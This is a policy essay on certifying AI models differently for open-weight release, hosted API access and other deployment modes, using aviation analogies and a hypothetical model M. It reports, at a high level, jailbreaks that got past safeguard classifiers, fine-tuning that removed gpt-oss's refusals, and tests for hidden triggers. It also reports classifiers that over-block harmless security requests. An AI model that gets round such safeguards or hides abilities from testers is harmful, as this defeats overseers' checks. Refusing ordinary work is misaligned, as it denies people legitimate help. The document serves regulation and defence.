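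Suppose a model refuses to help write a computer virus 999 times out of 1,000, with each attempt independent. If a hosted service closes an account after 20 refusals, a user with one account has about a 2 percent chance of getting help. Someone with a downloaded copy can run a program that tries 5,000 times overnight, which raises the chance to more than 99 percent, or can retrain the model to stop refusing. The same test result might justify approving the hosted service but would be almost meaningless for the download. The hosted service would also need another requirement, such as identity checks, because a user who can open ten accounts has an 18 percent chance. Identity checks would do nothing about copies already on people's computers.

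*Certified Safe* applies this reasoning to elicitation, the work of bringing out the most a model can do. Salvador would have testers use the methods available in the planned setting, so they should consider fine-tuning the model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) if the developer will publish the weights or let API customers fine-tune it. Some developers already accept this principle. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that evaluates whether risks will stay within its thresholds under "the target release approach". That developer tests a version of the model equipped with tools an attacker might use.

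The argument can also justify leaving requirements out. Salvador suggests that a model used only by trusted employees may need fewer bias requirements than one for the public. This is reasonable if the employees use it to write software, but if they use it to sort job applications, its failures expose applicants who never use the model themselves. An agency would need to know how the employees will use the model before dropping those requirements.

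### Whether capability matters more

One could object that the deployment setting matters less than what the model can do. A model that composes music is about as harmless on a million laptops as on one server, and a model that could design a pandemic virus would be alarming in any setting.

The objection that capability should decide the requirements is right at the extremes, but two models with nearly the same abilities can need different requirements if they are released differently. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before it published the model's weights in August 2025. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. Yet OpenAI could monitor the closed model's customers and cut off their access,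 which it could not do with people who downloaded gpt-oss-120b.

How much harm a model could do depends on its capability, but the deployment setting determines how much the developer can still do about it. A harmless model should therefore face few requirements in any setting. In *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), a submission to a US government agency, the coalition Partnership on AI argued that open models should face extra measures only where needed to address marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what people could already cause without the release.

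A model's capability can also determine which deployment modes are sensible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that different levels of risk may warrant different release strategies, such as gradual release or hosted access. Partnership on AI's *Developing General Purpose AI Guidelines* announced checklists for three combinations of capability and release: frontier models with restricted release, frontier models with closed development, and less advanced models with open release.

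### Theft, leaks and the lightest list

Approval for one deployment mode is of little use if the model soon ends up in another. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later. According to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. An approval limited to hosted access would then no longer have covered all the ways people could use the model.

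The risk of hosted access should include the chance that the weights leak, but the distinction between hosted access and open release still matters. Suppose a model would be 100 times as risky in open release as on a hosted service, and that it has a 5 percent chance of leaking. Hosting it is then about six times as risky as it would be without leaks (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95). That is much worse than the developer's tests of the hosted service would suggest, but still far below the risk of publishing the weights. The agency could require better protection of the weights, or refuse hosted access if even a small chance of a leak would be intolerable.

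Applicants could also exploit the modes, since Salvador would let a developer switch to another setting after failing a requirement. In many cases this is the right outcome, because a test for publishing weights is meant to keep developers who fail it from publishing them. Partnership on AI recommends restricting access to frontier models until their developers have demonstrated adequate safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise argues for allowing open-weight release where it is safe and deferring it where it is not.

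A company could change a deployment's category mostly in name, by calling a service with a million accounts "limited" or counting every contractor and business partner as internal. The agency should therefore write the answers to the six questions into the deployment card. If the developer later lets outside contractors use an internal model, for example, the answer about authority over the user changes and the developer needs a new approval.

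The agency should also avoid creating a mode whose requirements are obviously the lightest. The FAA's *Small Airplanes* explains that an aeroplane that meets the rules for transport aircraft does not automatically meet those for small ones. Differences in pilot training and crew numbers can mean that small aeroplanes need stricter cockpit design. Likewise, an AI company's staff may give an internal model access to the company's code and computers that no customer's copy would have. The rules for internal use could therefore drop some requirements about the public and add others about sabotage.

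Aviation regulators set fewer requirements for some aircraft but limit how they can be used. Under the eCFR, the FAA can approve an aircraft in the "restricted category" for special purposes such as crop spraying or weather control. It may drop requirements it finds inappropriate for that work, but the applicant must still show that nothing about the aircraft makes it unsafe when operated within the limits for its intended use.

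### A common core plus additions

Every model should meet a common core of requirements, with additions for each deployment mode the developer applies for. Four separate lists would waste effort, because some things need checking however people use the model, and most developers would want approval for more than one mode.

Light aircraft offer a precedent for varying requirements by use. The EU aviation regulator's *Type-Certificate Data Sheet* (EASA, 2025) lists the Cessna 172R, a four-seat aeroplane, in both the normal and utility categories. Under its original handbook, it may take off at up to 2,450 pounds in the normal category but only 2,100 in the utility category, where its centre of gravity must also stay within a narrower range. The utility limits are stricter because aircraft in that category may do more demanding manoeuvres. The former American rule, preserved in ChanRobles' *14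 C.F.R. § 23.3 Airplane categories*, limited normal aircraft to banks of 60 degrees, while utility aircraft could bank up to 90 degrees and, if approved for it, spin. A manufacturer could get most types of small aeroplane certified in several categories by meeting the requirements of each.

The FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced the old divisions of small aeroplanes by weight and propulsion with ones based on performance and risk. But other rules still allow one aircraft to be approved for several categories. Under the current eCFR, an aircraft can hold a restricted certificate along with most others if it meets each category's requirements when set up for that category and its operator can convert it by simple mechanical means. An inspector or qualified mechanic normally has to check it before it carries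 paying passengers again.

A developer can move a model from hosted access to open-weight release but can't move it back, whereas a pilot can take baggage out of a Cessna to fly it in the utility category and put it back the next day. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore concentrates on measures that take effect before release or keep working after people have the weights. If a released model later turns out to pose an unacceptable risk, only responses by the wider ecosystem remain. So an agency should require all the evidence for open-weight release beforehand, even if the model already has a good record as a hosted service.

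Partnership on AI's recommendations for specialised models illustrate how core requirements, and additions for particular deployment settings, might look. Its lists for open and restricted release have nearly identical entries on looking for new risks, security, company oversight and safety evaluation before release. It also asks developers of open models to build in safety features that users cannot easily remove, where this suits the model's purpose.

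An item belongs in the core if it matters in every deployment mode and the evidence for it does not depend on the mode. A measurement of the model's maximum capabilities meets both conditions, but a measurement of how well a filter blocks harmful requests does not, because anyone running their own copy of the model can leave the filter out.

### Three cases that fit no mode neatly

Some developers offer a fine-tuning API, which lets customers train a hosted model further without giving them the weights. The developer can still inspect the training data, watch how customers use the resulting model and withdraw it. This differs from ordinary hosted access only in who can alter the model, so the same requirements apply with one addition. The developer must also test altered versions, including ones that testers have deliberately trained to misbehave.

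**A copy on a customer's own servers.** A bank might want to run a model on its own machines to keep confidential data in-house. Solaiman and colleagues warn that developers can do little or no monitoring of a model that someone else hosts locally. The bank holds the weights, may be able to alter them and can keep running the model after the developer wants it withdrawn. In these respects the case resembles open-weight release, and treating it as hosted access because the bank pays for a licence would miss most of the risk. But the number of users is limited, and the bank has authority over its staff and a contract with the developer. The agency should apply the open-weight requirements on alteration and recall unless technical locks make them unnecessary. It should also make the bank responsible for logs and security.

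A cloud company can download an open model, add filters and sell access to it as a hosted service. The filters may protect people who use that service, but anyone else can still download the original model without them. The original developer therefore has to meet the open-weight requirements and cannot count those filters as evidence. The cloud company only has to meet requirements for its own service, such as monitoring. Partnership on AI also classifies such a model as open, whether people download it or use it through an API.

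In all three cases, the answers to the six questions are more useful than the name of the mode. Where an answer is uncertain, the agency could follow Partnership on AI's rule for capability, which is to pick the higher type when a model doesn't fit neatly into one.

### An example: model M

Consider a hypothetical model, M, whose developer wants approval for all four modes. M is good at finding software flaws, including serious ones that experienced human testers miss. It is moderately capable in biology. It gives useful help with ordinary laboratory work but adds little to what an expert knows. Training it took 6 × 10^25 operations.

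That is 40 percent below Salvador's threshold, so M would enter the certification process only as an exception. Salvador allows exceptions for novel features, including projected capabilities, and M's skill with software would be a good reason to make one. This example assumes that the agency does so.

The core requirements for M could look like this:

| Requirement in every mode | What would show that M meets it |
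|---|---|
| The developer deploys the model that the agency tested | A digital fingerprint of the weights, computed from the file itself, matches the one on the certificate |
| The developer knows what M can do at its strongest | Testers measure M's abilities in software and biology with fine-tuning and the best available tools. The agency repeats a sample and gets results within the stated margin of error |
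| M has no undisclosed abilities that a password or other trigger would unlock | Specialists with full access to the weights search for triggers, and the developer explains any large difference between M's behaviour in tests and in realistic work |
| Nobody takes the weights before the agency approves a deployment | An independent team tries to steal them and fails, using methods suited to the attackers M is likely to attract |
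| Testing M does not leave the public exposed to new software flaws | The developer has reported each serious flaw M found during testing to the software's maintainers, and has given them an agreed time to fix it |
| Users and inspectors can find out M's limits | The documentation describes the training, test results and known failures well enough for an outside engineer to repeat the main tests |
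| The agency learns about serious incidents | Named staff receive reports from users and researchers, and pass on serious incidents within 24 hours of confirming them |
| The agency knows when M changes | The developer gives notice before deploying a retrained version, which gets its own fingerprint and a repeat of the affected tests |

Testing M with fine-tuning in every mode goes further than Salvador's rule, since users of an ordinary hosted service could not fine-tune it. The extra testing is worthwhile for a model as good with software as M, because a thief could fine-tune a stolen copy. The developer would need the same results anyway to apply for open-weight release.

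The core sets no maximum for M's abilities because an agency might accept M's skill at finding software flaws in a service for vetted security companies but reject it in a public download. The core also omits the rate at which M refuses harmful requests, though many people would look for it there first. People who download M can train the refusals away, and a military customer may want help with some tasks that M should refuse to do for the public.

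## Requirements for open-weight release

If M's developer publishes the weights, most of the measures that normally follow an approval stop working. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) points out that the developer permanently loses its filters, monitoring, account bans and power to withdraw the model.

After two crashes, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX from March 2019 to November 2020. It could do this because airlines obey the FAA and can't hide an airliner. If an AI agency revoked an open model's certificate, law-abiding companies would stop offering the model, but every downloaded copy would still work. The limits on a deployment card would bind only people who chose to respect them. An attacker would keep using the old version even if the developer published a safer one.

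Approval for open-weight release is therefore final in practice. A period of hosted access beforehand can reveal problems while the developer can still withdraw the model, but only if it lasts long enough. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 24 October 2026. In its launch post, the company promised to release the weights by 4 November, which left 11 days to find problems.

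### Testing the model an attacker would build

Developers of open models have often reported refusal rates, which an attacker can change by retraining the model. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to measure what the model could do after such retraining.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether hostile fine-tuning could bring the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. Under OpenAI's rules, a model has High capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

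Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but couldn't build an equally good model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. They removed the model's refusals. They trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking exercises. They compared the results with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High.

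The altered model refused almost no requests and lost no ability. In biology, it beat o3 by one point on a single test and trailed it on OpenAI's other tests. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally a little better than the other open models, and in outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio it scored about 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek's model with web browsing. Training on the hacking exercises hardly helped. The altered model stayed below o3, and in simulated computer networks every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that the model did not reach High, and the company released it.

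An agency could copy much of this design, especially the explicit budget for the attacker and the scores before and after alteration. The comparison with other open models is also conservative. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models, so they probably scored lower than they would have after an attacker's changes, which would overstate what gpt-oss added.

The absolute result is less reassuring because nobody can reverse a release. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and small sets of training data. In the hacking tests, the model often failed because it managed its time badly or used its tools clumsily. Other people may later write software that corrects those faults, and the weights from August 2025 will still be available. The pass mark therefore needs a margin. If better tools typically add 10 points to a model's score in the years after release, an agency that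 wants the score to stay below 50 should refuse any model that scores above 40 when tested.

OpenAI also chose the attacker's budget, the tests and the standard for its own product. In a certification process, the agency would choose them and have its own people try to alter the model.

### Safeguards that survive alteration

Because refusals are easy to remove, researchers have looked for safeguards that stay in the weights. The most promising is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has less to recover.

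In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data from which they had filtered out text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the kind of text that had been removed. This was more than ten times what models with earlier safeguards, added after the main training, could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool.

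Results from larger models are weaker. OpenAI roughly halved the data from several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut, and found no clear difference in biology performance. However, halving the data is very different from removing it, since a large model can learn a lot from the remaining half.

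*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises Moonshot's account of how it limited its model's hacking ability in 2026. Moonshot noticed that the model was getting better at attacking software as training went on, although nobody had set out to teach it that. Before the open release, the company removed security-related data from two stages of training and kept the general coding tasks. On Moonshot's own benchmark of recently disclosed flaws, a version trained without this removal built working attacks within three attempts in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 81.0 percent for the released version. Maier points out that the latter figure is still high for a model anyone can download. The benchmark results also don't show how much of the lost 9.5 points an attacker could recover by fine-tuning.

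Filtering training data probably limits a model's knowledge more than its skills. It can keep a model from learning particular facts about a pathogen, but a model that can repair complicated software has already learned most of what it needs to break it. For M, filtering might therefore be a useful safeguard in biology but a poor one in software security.

Claims that a safeguard is durable also need adversarial testing. Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined several methods designed to withstand fine-tuning and found that they were very difficult to evaluate, and that a test could easily make a safeguard look more durable than it was. An agency should therefore credit a safeguard only against the kinds of attack that independent testers have tried on it.

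### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds, entered American policy in 2024 through a report on open weights by the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). The NTIA compared open models with closed ones and with existing technology. Dahlgren quotes the NTIA's conclusions that the government should not restrict open weights, but that it was too early to tell whether their marginal risks exceeded their benefits.

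It makes sense to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do, because refusing a model that adds none protects nobody. OpenAI's second question was a test of this kind. But each approved release expands what people can already do, which makes the test easier for the next applicant to pass.

Suppose an agency scores dangerous ability from 0 to 100, and the best open model scores 40. The rule lets a new model exceed the best open model by up to 5 points. Four developers in turn release models that score 44, 48, 52 and 56. All four pass, although the agency would have refused the last if it had come first. Wallace and colleagues warn about this series of small steps and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. With a fixed ceiling of 55, the agency would approve the first three models and refuse the fourth.

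Freezing the baseline at 40 would be even stricter, since only the first model would pass. But if someone else had since published a model that scored 50, the agency would be refusing models weaker than one already publicly available. A ceiling causes the same problem once an open model exceeds it.

Developers can also choose a convenient baseline. According to Maier, Moonshot's stated principle is that its open weights should not extend the frontier of hacking ability, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. This is a real restraint, but those closed models come with monitoring and account bans. Publishing the same ability without those safeguards adds risk even if the ability is old. The principle also permits more capable open releases each time a closed developer releases a stronger model.

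Capability scores leave out cost as well. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $12.50 per task for Anthropic's closed model Opus 4.5 and estimated a cost of $0.28 for the open DeepSeek V4-Pro. If two models have the same score but one lets a criminal make about 45 times as many attempts for the same money, that model is more useful to him. The agency should compare what an attacker could do with each model on a fixed budget.

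### How far open models trail closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. Kimi's lag had been only 64 days when its weights were released a month earlier. At their own releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B lagged by 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 by 130.

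The gap looks larger for cyberattacks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, compares GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), while the best closed models had reached 171. They advise caution because some scores come from only a few tests.

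In July, AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyberattacks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap was broadly unchanged. On three new simulated networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model from June, and was the first open model to do so. Neither model completed the hardest network.

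The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely explanation is that public questions leak into training data or influence how developers train. A regulator that relied on public benchmarks could therefore overestimate an open model, which is another reason for it to build up private tests.

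For a regulator, the gap between closed and open models is mainly a warning period. When a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, the agency should expect an open model to have it within about three to seven months, and should start writing the open-weight requirement immediately. Anthropic treated the gap as a warning period in April 2026, when it gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. By September, these Anthropic researchers judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks by itself.

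An agency that also examines models in internal use could get more warning than the public does. Raschka's method counts only released models, and he notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

The gap is short compared with a typical approval process. If an agency took nine months to decide on an application, other developers would probably have published several stronger models in the meantime, and the agency's marginal-risk comparison would be out of date. The rules should specify which date to use for the comparison. Using the decision date is more accurate, but it rewards applicants for waiting until others have raised the baseline.

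### The cases for lighter and stricter treatment

Supporters of open models point to benefits that closed models can't fully provide. Dahlgren, writing from an American defence perspective, argues that public weights let outsiders find vulnerabilities and diagnose failures, and that competition keeps buyers from depending on one supplier. He quotes analysts at the US government's cybersecurity agency who see "significant value in open foundation models". AISI, which uses open weights for some of its own safety research, adds that organisations can keep their data on their own machines and rely on a model that no supplier can change or retire. That permanence worries regulators, but it is a good reason for a hospital that has built a system around one model to choose open weights.

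The AI researcher Nathan Lambert goes further on cyber risk. He wrote in the autumn of 2026 that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Claude Mythos in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". He thought cyberattacks would have become more common, but without a sudden leap in danger. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little evidence that much had changed. A wave of serious vulnerabilities followed in October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He stresses that finding a way into a program is only one step of an attack.

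Fasano and colleagues found in simulated tests that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They conclude that releasing GLM-5.3 significantly increased what malicious actors can do, though they accept that defenders benefit too. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

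Epoch AI sells no such product, and its results support the claim about capability. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) examined Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Lambert and Anthropic's researchers disagree more about how much harm GLM-5.3 will lead to than about what it can do. A month or two without a major incident is weak evidence for a decision that lasts indefinitely. Lambert's confidence that people will patch problems as they appear is fairly reasonable for software, where a fix can reach millions of computers in days, but much less reasonable for an engineered virus. An agency could therefore accept more risk from open models in cybersecurity than in biology.

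### The EU's exemptions for open models

The EU AI Act imposes fewer requirements on open models. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open-source licence, with information on the model's architecture and use, does not have to prepare the technical documentation that regulators can otherwise request, or documentation for companies that build on the model. The developer must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

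The European Commission interprets "open" narrowly. Under its 2025 guidelines, a model does not qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or restricts companies with very many users, or if the developer charges for it.

The exemption does not apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations. M, trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, exceeds this threshold. The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. A separate exemption for open-source AI systems does not cover high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, or practices the Act prohibits.

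This division is sensible because the exemption mostly removes paperwork that published weights make less necessary. Its weakness is that it relies on compute. A small model trained to imitate a large one can be quite capable and still fall below the threshold, so it keeps the exemption unless the Commission designates it individually. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but once the weights are published, that only stops further official downloads.

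### Weights published abroad

Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so an American or European agency would often face a model whose developer never applied to it for certification. Hermanns, Lauber-Rönsberg and colleagues (2024), in *AI Act for the Working Programmer*, explain that the EU's rules cover a model developed anywhere once its developer places it on the EU market, which includes offering it as a direct download. This gives the EU a legal claim on the developer but no control over copies people have already downloaded.

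Governments have begun testing these models anyway. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open model at its release but was significantly less capable than the best closed American models. CAISI and AISI then examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The Decoder reports that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and that its safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks. Agencies can use such evaluations to warn defenders and to learn where the baseline is, but the evaluations don't prevent a release.

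Chinese developers respond to some of the same concerns. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons, and a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI believed it was the first Chinese lab to justify a delay publicly on those grounds. Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Of these safeguards, only the refusal training comes with the weights, which is consistent with what Anthropic's researchers found a month later.

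A national agency still has some leverage at home. It can require approval before a domestic cloud company offers a foreign model as a service, and the government can refuse to buy products built on unapproved models. These rules cover businesses, which account for much ordinary use, but not a criminal renting chips abroad. To counter that threat, a country has to rely on better-defended software, controls on dangerous biological materials and agreements with other governments on a common ceiling. Aviation regulators can recognise one another's certificates because each can also keep unapproved aircraft out of its airspace, but no regulator can keep unapproved weights out of its country.

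Foreign releases also weaken the reasons for blocking the release of a domestic model. When Amazon published Ergo on 1 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks and had a higher general score (337 against Ergo's 323). Blocking Ergo because of its general capability would have denied attackers very little. Before accepting this argument, the agency would need to test whether the domestic model is stronger in some dangerous area, easier to alter or much cheaper to run, any of which would make the argument fail.

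### Illustrative requirements for M

An agency could add the following requirements to M's common core before approving open-weight release. The numbers are illustrative, and a real agency would need evidence and public debate to set them.

| Requirement | Test | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Altered M gives novices little new help with biological threats | A hostile team with $5 million removes M's refusals and trains it in biology. Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills, some with altered M and some with the best existing open model. Both groups can search the web | Altered M raises the success rate by less than 10 percentage points, at the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval |
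| Altered M cannot reliably break into well-maintained software | A second team with the same budget trains M for attacks and gives it the best available tools. The agency supplies 100 private tasks on fully updated programs | Working attacks on at most 10 of the 100. This ceiling does not rise when other developers release stronger models |
| Filtering of M's biology data survives fine-tuning | Independent testers fine-tune M on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the developer removed | M's score on dangerous biology questions rises by at most 5 points |
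| Defenders get a head start | Vetted security teams use M as a hosted service, and the developer tracks every serious flaw they find | Six months of access, with fixes delivered to users for 95 percent of those flaws |

The biology study would be expensive because the agency would need about 250 people in each group to give a harmless model an 80 percent chance of passing, assuming a fifth of novices succeed with either model. M's description isn't enough to predict the result, because a model that adds little to an expert's knowledge could still help a beginner a great deal.

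Under the last requirement, a flaw counts as fixed only when the fix reaches users, because the Firefox attacks exploited the delay between publication and delivery.

M would probably fail the second requirement because it finds flaws that experienced testers miss. Its developer could retrain it without security data, but a reduction like Moonshot's would not bring a strong model close to 10 percent. The developer might then argue that foreign open models already exceed the ceiling. If tests with the same tools and budget showed that M added no capability beyond theirs, the agency could grant an exemption. It should record the decision as an exemption and leave the ceiling unchanged, so that the next applicant faces the same limit.

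## Requirements for API and other hosted access

If M stays on its developer's servers, customers use a system that includes the model, the filters around it, identity checks, usage limits, and staff who can cut off access. The agency should certify the whole system, because a model that is dangerous without safeguards can be acceptable with good ones.

Anthropic already sells the same underlying model as two products, Fable and Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has more permissive safeguards.

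### How each layer works

Refusal training is the only safeguard inside the model. Developers also surround the model with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look harmful. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5.2, another model answers instead. The older model Opus 4.8 takes cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 takes biology requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, this switch is automatic in most Claude applications, but API customers have to configure it themselves.

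The agency therefore has to test the fallback model too. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the previous version, Fable 5.1, ran on the fallback model. A less capable model gives an attacker less help, but the agency would still need to know how much help it gives.

Anthropic also sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin, since an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that carry little danger. The margin also blocks some legitimate users' requests. At the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in under 5 percent of sessions on average. But cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026)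 describes security researchers who set them off by asking Fable to review code or read a blog post. One of them, Matt Suiche, still thought it better to start strict and loosen later.

Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations, such as a customer splitting an attack into pieces that each look harmless. This requires stored data, so Anthropic keeps Fable users' conversations for 30 days by default. It is also introducing a system that lets companies keep the data in their own storage, where automated checks run. By default, the customer does any human review, so a company would be reviewing misuse by its own staff. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention. An agency should treat these accounts as a separate configuration, because they lack the monitoring across conversations that other accounts have.

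Account checks and rate limits restrict how often someone can try to get a harmful request past the safeguards, so a block rate means little unless the agency also knows how many attempts the system allows.

### Cutting everyone off

The developer can also suspend the whole service, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government applied export controls to both. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers could bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

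Stan (2026) reports in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity leaders objected to the ban. They argued that it deprived defenders of a tool while the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 filled the gap. Anthropic said the bypass was minor because every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but an agency could check the comparison. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, an issue of the AI safety newsletter AISN, gave more weight to the government's concern, arguing that Fable might pose a national security risk if people could easily get round the safeguards.

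The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Account checks matter to people who have done nothing wrong, because Anthropic could have suspended fewer customers with better information about them.

### Evidence that the safeguards work

The two sides had no agreed scale for the bypass's severity. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores a jailbreak, a technique for getting round safeguards, on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of harmful task it unlocks, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. An agency could set a repair deadline for each severity level before approving the system, instead of arguing about the deadline during an emergency.

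AISI's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out a broader method with five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes those safeguards, gathers evidence that they are sufficient, plans how to reassess them after deployment, and justifies its conclusion. This method fits certification well because the developer has to commit to a requirement before it sees the test results.

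AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents an example safety case that connects safeguard test results to a decision. A hypothetical developer hires experts to attack its safeguards and records how much effort a bypass takes. It then estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would deter and how much risk remains. The developer keeps testing after launch and raises its risk estimate if someone finds an easier bypass.

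Suppose 400 people a year would like to use M for a serious cyberattack. Testers need about 200 hours to find a bypass, and 5 percent of the 400 would persist for that long. If each of those 20 people has a 1 percent chance of carrying out an attack that would otherwise have failed, M adds 0.2 attacks a year. Now suppose somebody posts a bypass online and 360 of the 400 would use it. With the same 1 percent chance, M adds attacks at a rate of 3.6 a year while the bypass works. If the developer repairs it within three days, the expected total for the year is about 0.23 added attacks. If the repair takes 90 days, the total is just over 1.

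The share of attackers who would persist is largely a guess, so the totals are unreliable. The comparison between repair times is more reliable, and it justifies a separate pass mark for repair speed.

Hours of attack testing can also mislead. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported that testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early set of classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful answers. But that version refused too many harmless requests. A revised version let through 4.4 percent of automated attacks, compared with 86 percent without classifiers, and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In a public challenge soon afterwards, a participant found a universal jailbreak within about a week. The agency should therefore credit test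 hours only to the version that testers attacked, and record how skilled the testers were and what they stood to gain.

More recent evidence is encouraging but less detailed. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that two outside organisations and automated tests by the company Gray Swan found no critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, a document of test results published with the model, called breaking the safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

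False alarms need their own limit because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are serious attempts at misuse. A classifier that catches 99 percent of these and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will block 99 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones. Only about one in 1,000 blocked conversations would be harmful, so a developer that closed accounts after a single flag would mostly be punishing innocent people.

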